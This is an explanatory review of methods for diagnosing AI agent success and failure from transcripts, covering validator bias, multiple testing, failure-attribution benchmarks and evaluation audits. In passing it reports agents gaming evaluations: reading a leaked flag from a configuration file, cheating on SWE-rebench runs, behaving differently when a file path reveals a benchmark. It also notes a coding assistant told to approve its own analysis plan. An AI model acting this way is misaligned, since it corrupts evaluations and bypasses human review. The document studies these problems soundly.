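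A task contributes only if the agent both succeeded and failed on it. If the agent's chance of success on a task is q, the probability of seeing both outcomes in r runs is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.8 this is 48% with three runs and 89% with ten.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) applied this design to Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday and professional tasks involving 604 tools. In the published data, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 65.0% had only failures, 12.5% had only successes and 22.5% (515 pairs) had both. The comparison could use only those 515 pairs.

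Lee wanted to know whether successful runs keep closer to the usual way of doing a task. A task's usual set contains the tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs. A run's adherence is the number of tools in both the run and the usual set, divided by the number in either. If the usual set has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4 = 0.5. Lee built the usual set from successful runs by other model families, because including a model's own successes would make its successful runs look more typical than they are. This left 488 combinations with enough data.

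On average, adherence was 0.060 higher in a model's successful runs than in its failed runs of the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference was 0.082 when Lee allowed the models' own successes into the usual set, and 0.036 when Lee excluded tools whose names contain the subject of the task, which almost any competent run would use. The difference is small but fairly robust, and it can't come from task difficulty or from one model being better than another. However, in about 40% of the model-task combinations, the successful runs were no closer to the usual tools than the failed ones.

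Lee reasons that two runs of one model on one task differ only by random sampling, and concludes that straying from the usual tools causes failure. But sampling affects everything in a run, not just the choice of tools, so an agent that misreads a file early on may then both try unusual tools and fail. The difference between successful and failed runs was close to zero halfway through and became clear only towards the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, but the timing fits equally well if agents start trying other tools when they are already in trouble. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved could cause both the straying and the failure. Lee also uses a statistical model to estimate that restarting the runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, but nobody restarted any runs to test this.

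Successful and failed episodes of the same task may also differ less than the pooled figures suggest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on simple features of the transcripts, such as message lengths, error words and repetition. For three Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 throughout. A language model that reads for meaning might find differences that these features miss, but it would not be surprising if a large pooled difference disappeared within tasks.

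### Validators that can see the ending

In one of Lee's examples, the usual set contains a tool that fetches data, a tool that writes a file and a tool called "claim_done", which the agent calls to declare that it has finished. The successful run took six steps. A failed run began with the same five steps, then fetched a web page, made 32 more unusual calls and ended without writing the file. Its adherence is low partly because the file was never written, and not writing the file is close to the definition of failure. A run in which the agent never calls "claim_done" loses adherence in the same way.

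This is outcome leakage, where a description that should explain the result includes information about the result. The hypothesis that one side of a negotiation accepts the offer had the same problem. A partial fix is to accept only hypotheses about what the agent does before the outcome is settled. This rule would allow "the agent looked up the region codes before filtering" but exclude "the agent never produced a usable file".

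Leakage can also come from the validator. Many failed transcripts end with an error message or an apology, and a model that has seen such an ending may judge the earlier steps more harshly. For example, the validator might check the hypothesis "the agent ignored a warning" on data where no agent did so. If it wrongly reports the behaviour in 10% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the result is a false gap of 20 percentage points. With 100 episodes in each group, the p-value would be about 0.0004, low enough to pass even D5's strict filter.

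*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation between true and measured rates. In slightly different notation, it is

m = f + (h − f) p

Here p is the true share of episodes with the behaviour and m is the share that the validator reports. The validator reports the behaviour with probability h (the hit rate) when it is present and f (the false-positive rate) when it is absent. If p is zero, m equals f, so any difference in f between successes and failures looks like a difference in behaviour.

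If the validator's error rates are the same in both groups, its errors make a real difference look smaller on average, but they don't create one where none exists. Suppose h is 0.8 and f is 0.1 in both groups, and the behaviour occurs in 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The validator will report it in 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 52% of the successes and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 31% of the failures, so the true gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.21.

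The shrinkage can be severe. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked agents handling customer transactions and found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. A hit rate of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would shrink a true gap of 0.30 to a measured gap of 0.045.

If h and f are known, the equation can be solved for the true share: p = (m − f) / (h − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a calibration set, a sample of items with known correct labels. This works well for a good validator, but for a poor one h − f is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. In one part of the data in *Catching One in Five*, the model reported no defects, so no formula can recover the true share from its reports.

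For agent episodes, the validator has to be calibrated separately for successes and failures. In the earlier example, no agent ignored the warning, but the validator's false-positive rate was 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for failures. If its hit rate is 0.8 and both groups are corrected with the average false-positive rate of 0.2, the corrected shares are −17% for successes and +17% for failures, which widens the false gap from 20 points to 33. Using each group's own rate brings both shares back to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same danger in content moderation, where the correction goes wrong if labelling errors are concentrated in certain kinds of item.

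Even when the outcome label is hidden from a validator, its error rates can differ between successful and failed episodes. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 agent transcripts with every step marked as correct or incorrect, found that failed episodes were longer in three of its four datasets. Suppose a validator reads an episode in pieces and reports a behaviour if any piece seems to show it. If it has a 2% false-positive rate per piece and its errors are independent, it will wrongly report the behaviour in 18% of ten-piece episodes that lack it and 33% of twenty-piece ones. Failed episodes that are twice as long could therefore show a 15-point gap from length alone. Successful episodes in *AgentProcessBench* also contained incorrect steps, so the number of mistakes a validator finds in each group may depend partly on how thoroughly it checks.

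Dubois and colleagues suggest that the model's context can include the original evaluation score. The score may help the model interpret an episode, but including it is a bad idea when comparing successes with failures. Their advice to check the model against human labels on a sample of both passed and failed episodes is more useful here, because it allows error rates to be measured separately for the two groups.

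Another precaution is to cut off each transcript after a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed fraction of the episode. A fragment that is a fixed fraction reveals the episode's full length, since a quarter of an 80-step episode is 20 steps and a quarter of a 40-step episode is ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one published predictor reached an AUROC of 0.63 when given the first quarter of each episode, but only 0.57 when given a similar number of steps at a fixed cut. The final length alone gave 0.61. Lee's comparison of runs at 50% and 75% of their length has the same weakness.

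A fixed cut excludes episodes that ended before it, so comparisons between different cuts should use only episodes that reached the latest cut. It also removes late events, such as the agent checking its final answer. To test hypotheses about the ending, the validator must be given the ending, which makes it even more important to measure the validator's errors in each group.

Even a high hit rate can be misleading. *trajectory-judge* (2026) asks whether language models notice faults in an agent's work that don't change its final reply. It warns that hit rates measured without paired transcripts can make a model seem better at detecting faults than it is. For example, a validator that reported a fault in 90% of all failed episodes, whatever they contained, would seem to catch 90% of the faults in them. Testing it on paired transcripts, two versions of the same episode with and without the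 fault, would expose this.

### What chance alone produces

A system like D5 may test 60 hypotheses at a time. If none of them is true and each has a 5% chance of passing the test anyway, three will pass on average. If the tests are also independent, the probability that at least one passes is 95%. The false hypotheses that pass will sound plausible, because a language model wrote them to sound that way.

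Testing features instead of hypotheses involves many more tests, which produce more false positives. If none of the 262,000 features in the Diplomacy study had changed over training, a 5% threshold would still have let through about 13,000. Yan and colleagues sensibly used the correlations only to select candidates for further checks.

In a smaller example, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the twelve small bugs that no agent solved with 25 similar ones that every agent solved, on 90 features of the tasks. Five features had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce 4.5 on average. Three of the five had p-values of 0.003 or less, where chance would produce about 0.3, and all three concerned how much the benchmark's tests required. The other two, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.025, are much weaker evidence.

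The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 60 hypotheses require a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. The Holm–Bonferroni method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used this method for their within-task tests, and a result with a p-value of 0.027 was not significant after the correction. The number of tests has to include hypotheses that the researcher discarded or reworded after seeing the results.

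The size of the sample sets another limit. With 100 episodes in each group and a behaviour that occurs in about half of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.14

A measured gap of 10 percentage points is therefore compatible with no difference. The thirteen findings that people confirmed for D5 had an average validity score of 0.12, and differences of that size would often go undetected with 100 agent episodes per group. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 800 episodes per group.

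Even this assumes that episodes are independent, and runs of the same task are not. Suppose the successes are ten runs each of ten tasks and the failures are ten runs each of ten other tasks. If a third of the variation in the behaviour is between tasks, the margin of error doubles to 28 points. Comparing successes and failures within the same task avoids much of this problem, because whatever the runs of a task have in common cancels out.

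Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues handle the dependence by shuffling outcomes at random among the runs within each task, so each task keeps its number of successes and failures. They recalculate their measure after each shuffle and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one. The same procedure works for V_within. It needs a fair number of tasks, because the outcomes of a task with three runs and one success can be arranged in only three ways.

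A hypothesis should also be tested on different episodes from the ones that suggested it. With agents, it is best to split the data by task, so that no task has runs on both sides. Otherwise a quirk of one task could suggest a hypothesis and then confirm it. But setting aside half of 200 episodes leaves 50 successes and 50 failures for testing, and the margin of error grows from 14 points to about 20. Running the agent again on new tasks is better if the budget allows.

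### Cues that are always present

An agent's success may depend on something in the environment that nobody intended to matter. Suppose the sales database agent has learned to rely on region names that match the wording of the task. The names match in 950 of 1,000 episodes, and the agent succeeds in 90% of those. In the other 50, the names don't match, for instance because the database uses "N" for North, and the agent succeeds in only 20%.

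| | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names match | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Names do not match | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 865 | 135 |
| Share with matching names | 95.0% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

"The region names match the task" has a validity score of about 0.28, so a comparison of successes and failures can find the cue. A proposer could still miss it because the match is a fact about the database. A summary of the agent's actions may not mention it, and an analysis restricted to the agent's own text leaves out the database's reply.

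Now suppose the names match in all 1,000 episodes. The cue is present in every success and every failure, so its validity score is zero, however much the agent depended on it. Something irrelevant, like the name of the database software, would also score zero. More episodes or a better validator would not change either score.

Comparing within tasks makes this problem worse. If each task has its own database, the names match in either all runs of a task or none, so every V_t is zero even though the cue varies between tasks. Pooling runs across tasks could reveal the cue, but would mix its effect with that of task difficulty. A difference that appears only in the pooled data is therefore not evidence by itself, though it may be worth testing in an experiment.

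An agent's habits can also be constant across its episodes. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, Claude 3 Opus began editing code at its first step on every task and solved only 15% of them. Comparing its successes with its failures could not identify this habit as a weakness, because both contain it. Comparing all 19 agents suggests that it is one, since agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But the sample for this correlation is only 19 agents, however many transcripts they produced, and the agents differ in many other ways.

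Accidental cues occur in real evaluations. AgentHarm is a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers noticed this only later. If every episode contains such a path, a list of differences between compliant and refusing agents will not include it.

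Only new episodes with the cue removed or changed can show whether the agent relies on it. In the database example, someone could rerun 100 episodes with "North" replaced by "N" in the data and everything else unchanged. Successes should fall from about 90 to about 20 if the agent depends on the match, but stay near 90 if the 50 episodes without a match merely came from harder tasks. But someone has to suspect the cue before they can change it, and they can't find a cue that is present in every episode by comparing successes with failures.

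## Invented patterns, and tests where the right answer is known

Comparing successes with failures can miss a real cue. It can also produce a confabulated pattern, which is a fluent, plausible hypothesis that the transcripts do not support. Roig's team ran into this when the models they tried cited specific episodes as evidence for findings that didn't hold up.

Suppose a proposer reports, citing step 5 of episode 17, that the sales database agent succeeds when it reads its output file back. The report can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check.

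The proposer may have made up the event, when the agent actually did something else at step 5 of episode 17. Looking up the citation catches this, and a program can do most of the looking up if the proposer has to quote the transcript word for word.

A proposer can cite a real event and still be wrong that it separates successes from failures. For example, the agent may have read the file back in episode 17, but it may also do so in 40% of its successes and 40% of its failures. Looking up citations won't catch this error, because a proposer can cite five genuine examples from the successes and never mention the failures. Someone has to count the behaviour in both groups, over episodes the proposer has not read.

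A difference can also be real without causing success. The agent might read its file back in 60% of successes and 30% of failures only because many failing runs hit the step limit before there is a file to read. The pattern is in the transcripts, so it is not confabulated in the strict sense, but telling the agent to read its files back would not help. Only an intervention can catch this error, by giving the agent that instruction, running it again and checking whether it succeeds more often.

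### Finding errors in single transcripts

Several benchmarks measure how accurately a language model reads a single transcript. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 transcripts in which four annotators with software debugging experience marked 841 errors. Most of the transcripts come from GAIA, a set of research questions for web-searching agents, and the rest come from SWE-bench. A model has to name the step (a single model call or tool call) at which each error occurs and pick one of more than 20 categories. A reported error counts as correct only if the step and category both match.

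Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18% on the GAIA transcripts and 5% on the SWE-bench ones, or about 11% overall. Three of the eight could not process the SWE-bench set, whose transcripts average over 600,000 tokens. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*.

| Model and method | GAIA | SWE-bench |
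|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole transcript in one prompt (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole transcript in one prompt | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole transcript in one prompt | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole transcript in one prompt | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, each step judged separately | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than the old one when they read the whole transcript at once, even though the test left out transcripts that were too long for them. The last row comes from a pipeline in which GPT-5.4 judges each step separately against fixed criteria. Further prompts are used to judge the run as a whole, and a language model then translates the verdicts into TRAIL's categories. With this pipeline, GPT-5.4 scored four times as high on GAIA and over forty times as high on SWE-bench as it did when reading the whole transcript at once. The researchers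 work at Deepchecks and the pipeline is their own product, so an independent test would be welcome.

Part of the gap may exist because a model must locate an error by returning the step's identifier, a string of sixteen random-looking characters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 located no errors correctly in the SWE-bench transcripts, although it named the kinds of error in them better than any of the 2025 models did. About 29% of steps in TRAIL contain an error, so random guessing should have located some. The model may have recognised the errors but failed to return the right identifiers.

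The scores also measure only the share of reported errors that are correct, so a model isn't penalized for errors it overlooks. TRAIL's labels are inconsistent too. In one run shown by Madvil and colleagues, an agent repeats the same malformed tool call, and the annotators blamed the tool's step in two cases and the model's step in the next two. Two categories, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", have almost the same definition. Even a model that read every run perfectly would therefore score well below 100%.

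### Finding the step that lost the run

A second group of benchmarks has one right answer per transcript, the step at which the run went irretrievably wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method tested identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the responsible step in only 14.2%.

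Models have improved on this test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two versions of GPT-5.6 and for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They found the right step in 43 to 52% of the shorter transcripts, which average nine steps, and in 25 to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. The percentages imply about 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones. On the long transcripts, the best model was therefore right 11 times and the worst 7 times, which is too few to rank the five models.

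Zheng and colleagues also argue that small models' internal activity contains information missing from their answers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, found the right step in 48% of short transcripts. The model's written answers were right for 11 to 14%. But the probe was trained on labelled transcripts from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where in a run the marked step usually falls. A probe on a model with only half a billion parameters reached 37%, which strengthens that suspicion.

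People can also disagree about which step is the right one. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Who&When, which is the earliest step where correcting the action and rerunning from that point would turn the failure into a success. One rerun is not enough to establish this, because an agent that solves a task half the time will succeed in roughly half of its reruns from an early step even without a correction.

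*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a more careful version, which repeatedly reruns 47 failed coding runs from different points to find the decisive step, where the chance of success drops. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and it was never the last step. In one run on a Django bug, the decisive step was step 6 of 68, and the first explicit sign of failure appeared 40 steps later, at step 46.

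*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the earliest deviation that led to the failure, which can come several steps earlier. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the judgements of several experts, with their reasons, instead of a single answer. Some answers marked wrong on Who&When are probably defensible.

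Injecting a known error avoids this dispute. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, then injects an error there. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. Each failed run is paired with a successful run that is identical up to the injected error, which makes the collection unusually well suited to comparing success with failure. However, injected errors may be cruder than the ones agents make unprompted. *AgenTracer* used injected faults and replays to train a model with 8 billion parameters. That model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18%, so the low scores of general-purpose models are not the best achievable on this task.

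Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which relies less on the model's judgement. AgentRx uses the descriptions of the agent's tools and the policy it works under to generate rules that a program can check, such as "do not delete data without user confirmation". The program applies each rule only at the steps where it is relevant and logs every violation with its evidence. A language model then uses the log to pick the first unrecoverable error and assign it to one of nine categories. On 115 annotated failures from customer service, incident management and web tasks, AgentRx's accuracy in locating the error was 23.6 percentage points higher than that of prompting alone.

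A log of this kind protects well against fabricated events, because each entry points to a recorded step. But it misses errors that the rules don't cover. A tool description is unlikely to yield the rule that an agent should look up the region codes before filtering, so episode B, in which the agent filters by "North" and gets 0, could pass every check.

### Explaining from memory

A model may also base its explanation of a failure more on prior knowledge of the task than on the transcript. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents trained by reinforcement learning on two well-known games. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and 44 in Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. For a third set of explanations, the researchers removed every mention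 of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the numbers that describe the craft's position and motion. If the models had been relying on prior knowledge of the game, their explanations should have become worse, but the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, and only one researcher checked the grades. The agent in Frozen Lake also slips at random, so some of its falls may have involved no mistake, and a model asked for the cause of such a fall may well invent one. The models were shown only failures, so an explanation such as "the craft descended too fast" could earn a good grade even if the craft descended just as fast in its successful landings.

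### From one transcript to hundreds

None of these accuracies can be used as a validator's hit rate. Picking the decisive step out of 29 is much harder than answering whether the agent read a file back. The airline audit, in which models followed a fixed procedure and caught nearly all the flawed tasks, is a closer comparison. But checking some hypotheses, such as "the agent's decisive mistake was a wrong early assumption", requires finding the decisive mistake first, and current models do that less than half the time on long transcripts.

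The validator's random mistakes partly average out over hundreds of transcripts, but they also make a real difference look smaller, so detecting it takes more episodes. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(h − f)², where h is the validator's hit rate and f is its false-positive rate. A validator with h − f of 0.3 needs about five times as many episodes as one with 0.7.

Errors in the same direction don't average out over more episodes. Suppose that 70 of 100 failed episodes were caused by an early wrong assumption and 30 by a late slip. The analysing model correctly identifies 40% of the early causes and otherwise picks the first visible error, which comes late. It will then attribute 28 failures to early causes and 72 to late ones, making the rarer cause look more common. Ten thousand episodes would give the same proportions. The Django run, with its 40-step delay, suggests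 that this is a realistic worry.

### Planted rules

Finding a pattern across many transcripts is a different task from reading one well, and the planted differences of 2023 were an early test of it. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 194 datasets. In the artificial ones, a formula or a small decision tree assigns the outcome, and a language model writes texts that contain the relevant facts. For example, the hidden rule might be that a college admits applicants with an A in mathematics. The proposer gets the texts and outcomes and has to recover the rule.

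The score is the hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = share of true features found × average correctness of their stated effects

A model that finds three of four features and gets the effect of two of those three right scores 3/4 × 2/3 = 50%. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini and a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Both used a method that repeatedly writes new hypotheses for the cases its existing ones get wrong.

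| Condition | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, no noise or distractors | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Outcomes flipped at random in some cases | 40.0% | 36.2% |
| Irrelevant features added | 38.3% | 41.7% |

Rules that combine several conditions were also difficult. At the greatest depth, the best model recovered 38.8%. Agent transcripts have all three difficulties at once: graders make mistakes, most of what an agent does is irrelevant to the outcome, and success may depend on two habits together. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better, but the same difficulties are likely to remain.

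Perhaps the most useful result is that, given only the task description and no data, all four models in the study recovered more than half of the college admission rules at the easiest level. They scored below 20% on rules about elections and personality, however. So a proposer can state a true pattern without having found it in the data. A model asked why agents succeed could probably also produce plausible answers without the transcripts, for instance that successful agents plan ahead and check their work. Such an answer may be true, but it is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the transcripts.

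Liu and colleagues then inverted the admission rules, so that the college admitted students with an F in mathematics. Most of the models still found the inverted rule when it was simple, but with more features or conditions, the average discovery rate fell below 15%. This is a bad sign for anyone hoping to learn something surprising about an agent, since the model wouldn't expect a surprising pattern either.

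The discovery rate has a serious gap for this purpose because it does not fall when a model adds false hypotheses to true ones. A list of 20 hypotheses that includes all four true rules scores 100%. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how well a model predicts new outcomes from the hypotheses. On real datasets, accuracy was 75 to 78% with hypotheses drawn from data and research literature, and 62 to 63% with hypotheses written from the task description alone. False hypotheses presumably lower that accuracy, but it doesn't show how many there are.

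*Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents a benchmark with more misleading data. One of its seven kinds of planted rule is Simpson's reversal, where a relationship changes direction once the data are split into groups. A proposer that reads only pooled data would get such a rule backwards, just as pooling an easy and a hard task made testing look harmful. The benchmark is also designed to accept a true hypothesis that nobody planted, and to reject one that has the right variables but the wrong direction.

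### The shuffled-label test

Every artificial dataset in HypoBench contains a rule to find. To learn how often a proposer reports patterns where there are none, someone has to give it groups that do not differ. For agent transcripts this takes four steps:

1. Shuffle the outcome labels within each task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did.
2. Run the whole procedure on the shuffled data, with the same prompt, number of hypotheses, validator and threshold as in the real analysis.
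3. Count the hypotheses that pass.
4. Repeat this for 19 different shuffles, and compare the counts with the count for the real labels.

If 15 hypotheses pass with the real labels and an average of three pass with shuffled ones, about a fifth of the 15 may be false. The real count has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the counts from all 19 shuffles by luck alone. The proposer has to run again on every shuffle because the test measures the effect of choosing among thousands of possible patterns. If one pass over 200 episodes takes 10 million tokens, the validator alone would read 190 million tokens across the 19 shuffles.

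The prompt should let the proposer answer that there is no consistent difference, because a model that must produce ten hypotheses will produce ten whatever the data. Reading the hypotheses from the shuffled runs also helps. If "successful agents verify their results" keeps appearing under random labels, it probably comes from the model's priors. Asking the same model for hypotheses without any transcripts also reveals these priors and takes less compute.

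If a run labelled "success" ends with an apology and an error message, the proposer may detect that the labels are wrong and behave differently. One solution is to cut off the endings in both the real and the shuffled analysis. Another is to split only the successful episodes into two random halves and call them group 1 and group 2, but this also removes the words "success" and "failure" and any expectations they trigger.

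A validator can pass the shuffling test even if it judges failed episodes more harshly because it can see how they end. Shuffling spreads the failed episodes over both groups, so the false difference that this bias creates disappears. Shuffling also removes differences that are real but not causal, so the test cannot show which differences are causal.

A proposer that never reports anything would easily pass this test, so the test should be paired with one that has a planted answer. The method behind Who&When Pro could be used to inject the same kind of error into 60% of the episodes in one group and 10% in the other, to see whether the proposer finds the difference.

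### When a strict validator is not enough

A strict validator can make a proposer's inventions harmless, because a pattern that passes validation is no less credible for having started as a guess. The validator's large effect in the 2023 test of planted differences supports this. For fabricated events and false differences, the argument holds if the validator reads full episodes that the proposer has not seen, makes the same proportion of mistakes in both groups, and applies a threshold that reflects the number of hypotheses.

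*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes an even stricter check, for patterns in failures. A description such as "the agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report" must be judged true or false of each failure, and an attempted save that fails does not count. The system then builds new tasks, checks that they are valid, and runs the same agent on them to see whether the error recurs. An error that recurs is not specific to the old transcripts, but it could be equally common in successful runs.

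The reply fails when the proposer and validator share a bias. If both models tend to describe successful agents as careful, the proposer is likely to suggest a hypothesis about careful checking and the validator to confirm it, especially if the validator's input shows that the run succeeded. Vague wording makes this worse. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the example "Sam is a dragon", which implies danger to an English reader and good fortune to a Chinese one. "The agent verified its result" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the agent reran a query or just wrote that the answer looks right.

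It fails completely for differences that are real but not causal, because a perfect validator will confirm them.

A proposer that guesses freely also makes true patterns harder to confirm, because each extra hypothesis makes the corrected test stricter. Suppose a behaviour is 20 percentage points more common in successes, with 100 episodes in each group and the behaviour present in about half of them. Tested alone at the 5% level, the difference has about an 80% chance of passing. With the Bonferroni correction for 60 hypotheses, the chance falls to about 30%, and for 600 it falls to about 14%. A validator also can't confirm a pattern that the proposer never suggested, and in HypoBench proposers usually missed complicated, counterintuitive rules.

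## Evidence from audits of agent evaluations

Tests with planted rules and injected errors measure how well a model finds something a researcher put into the data. In a real evaluation, nobody knows beforehand what there is to find. An auditor reads the transcripts to learn whether the scores mean what they seem to mean, and can often test a suspected fault by fixing it and running the agent again. If the score then changes as expected, the fault was probably real and affected the result.

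Auditors used to do all of this by hand. OpenAI's researchers found that faulty tests and broken environments in SWE-bench caused correct solutions to fail, so they paid software engineers to screen the problems, which took months. Language models now do much of the reading, but an audit still requires a hypothesis, which can come from a user's question, categories an analyst draws up beforehand, or a statistical comparison of two sets of transcripts.

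### Questions from a user

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Docent, a tool that the research organisation Transluce released in March 2025. A user types a question, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to the task, and a language model searches all the transcripts and writes a short description of each match. A large model then proposes groups for these descriptions, and a smaller model assigns each description to a group. The user can also change something in an episode and restart it from a saved point.

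Their main example is InterCode, a set of fairly easy hacking exercises in which an agent has to recover a hidden string, the flag. GPT-4o succeeded in 68.6% of its runs, with five runs on each of 79 tasks. The researchers had Docent group the reasons the agent got stuck, and noticed that many involved missing programs. They then asked which programs the agent had tried to use, installed 14 packages and turned on network access. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 78%.

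With 395 runs in each condition, chance alone would rarely produce a gain of 9.4 percentage points. The gain equals about 30% of the runs that had failed, so the environment caused many of the failures that the original score counted against the model. The researchers made all fifteen changes at once, so only further runs with some of the changes left out could show how much each contributed. In its short summary, Transluce credits the gain to the added packages, but in at least one task the agent needed the internet to download a program.

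After the repair, GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks in all five runs. The researchers examined these by hand and found that four were broken. One had an error in the answer key, and two required the agent to look at an image, which the scaffold did not support. In the fourth, the agent had to identify the owner of an internet address, but the owner had since changed.

GPT-4o solved five of the other seven tasks after the researchers gave hints or edited its work. In one task, it had copied octal numbers as if they were decimal, and it succeeded after a suggestion to consider other encodings. In another, the researchers edited its code three times so that it stopped relying on variables that no longer existed. These interventions help show where the agent got stuck, but a hint can give away most of the solution. For one task, the researchers had to search the web to learn that the flag was in unused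 disk space before suggesting this possibility to the agent.

A finding about why an agent fails can be correct even if fixing the problem does not raise the score. In the same task, the agent had trouble opening a disk image. Suggesting a different tool solved that problem, but the success rate did not rise because the agent then failed to investigate a suspicious file.

The researchers also used Docent to search for unintended shortcuts in Cybench, a harder set of hacking exercises in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12 of 40 tasks at least once. In one task the agent had solved, it could read the flag in a configuration file. When the researchers removed the flag from what the agent saw, it failed all ten further attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the agent might occasionally solve the task properly, but the leak is the obvious explanation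 for its original success.

Another intervention tested the accidental cue in AgentHarm, the error message with "benchmark" and "harmful_tools" in its file path. In one transcript, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after receiving this message. When the researchers shortened the path and resumed the episode, Claude complied, but one rerun is not enough to rule out chance.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives". In the InterCode audit, a false positive would have wasted little more than the time needed to check it. False positives do more harm when someone calculates a rate directly from the model's matches, such as the share of runs in which an agent cheated.

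### Analyses written by a coding assistant

By June 2026, Transluce had moved more of the work to language models. Users tell a coding assistant such as Claude Code what they want to know, and the assistant writes a short program called an analysis plan. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding assistants may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that the final output does not reveal these mistakes. The plan therefore separates query steps, which select and count transcripts with database commands, from reading steps, which give the selected material to a language model. Users can inspect and approve each reading step before it runs.

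In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query selects 100 transcripts and a small model describes each one's mistakes in a sentence or two. A larger model then sorts the descriptions into five to ten categories. No prompt has to hold more than one transcript, but the categories depend on very short descriptions. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that a step can cite only what its own prompt contained. The larger model can therefore cite the descriptions but not the transcripts, so anyone checking a category has to go back through the earlier step.

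Another method comes closer to comparing success with failure. Transluce used it to study why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. For tasks on which the newer model did worse, a reading model compared one of its failed runs with the older model's successful runs on the same task. The reading model also had to judge whether avoiding the failure mattered to the success of those runs.

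This design holds the task fixed but not the agent, so some of the differences may only reflect how the older model usually behaves. Asking a model whether a difference mattered is a sensible precaution, but its answer is a judgment about cause that only a new run could test.

In a demonstration on SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark, the assistant selected 200 successful runs and had GPT-5.5 look for cheating in them. Transluce reports that it found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The plan left out the failed runs, so the demonstration could not show whether cheating was just as common in them.

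A plan protects against mistakes only if someone reads it, and the sample requests in *Docent Agent* instruct the assistant to accept its own plan automatically, which removes the human check before the analysis runs. Even when a person approves the plan, the reading model can still misjudge a transcript.

### Categories chosen in advance

In an open search, the user can change the question after every answer. The UK AI Security Institute has built tools for a more structured approach, in which analysts define what they are looking for and apply that definition to every transcript. The institute and Meridian Labs developed one such tool, Inspect Scout, a library that runs programs called scanners. A scanner either searches for fixed text or gives the transcript to a language model with a question and a set of permitted answers.

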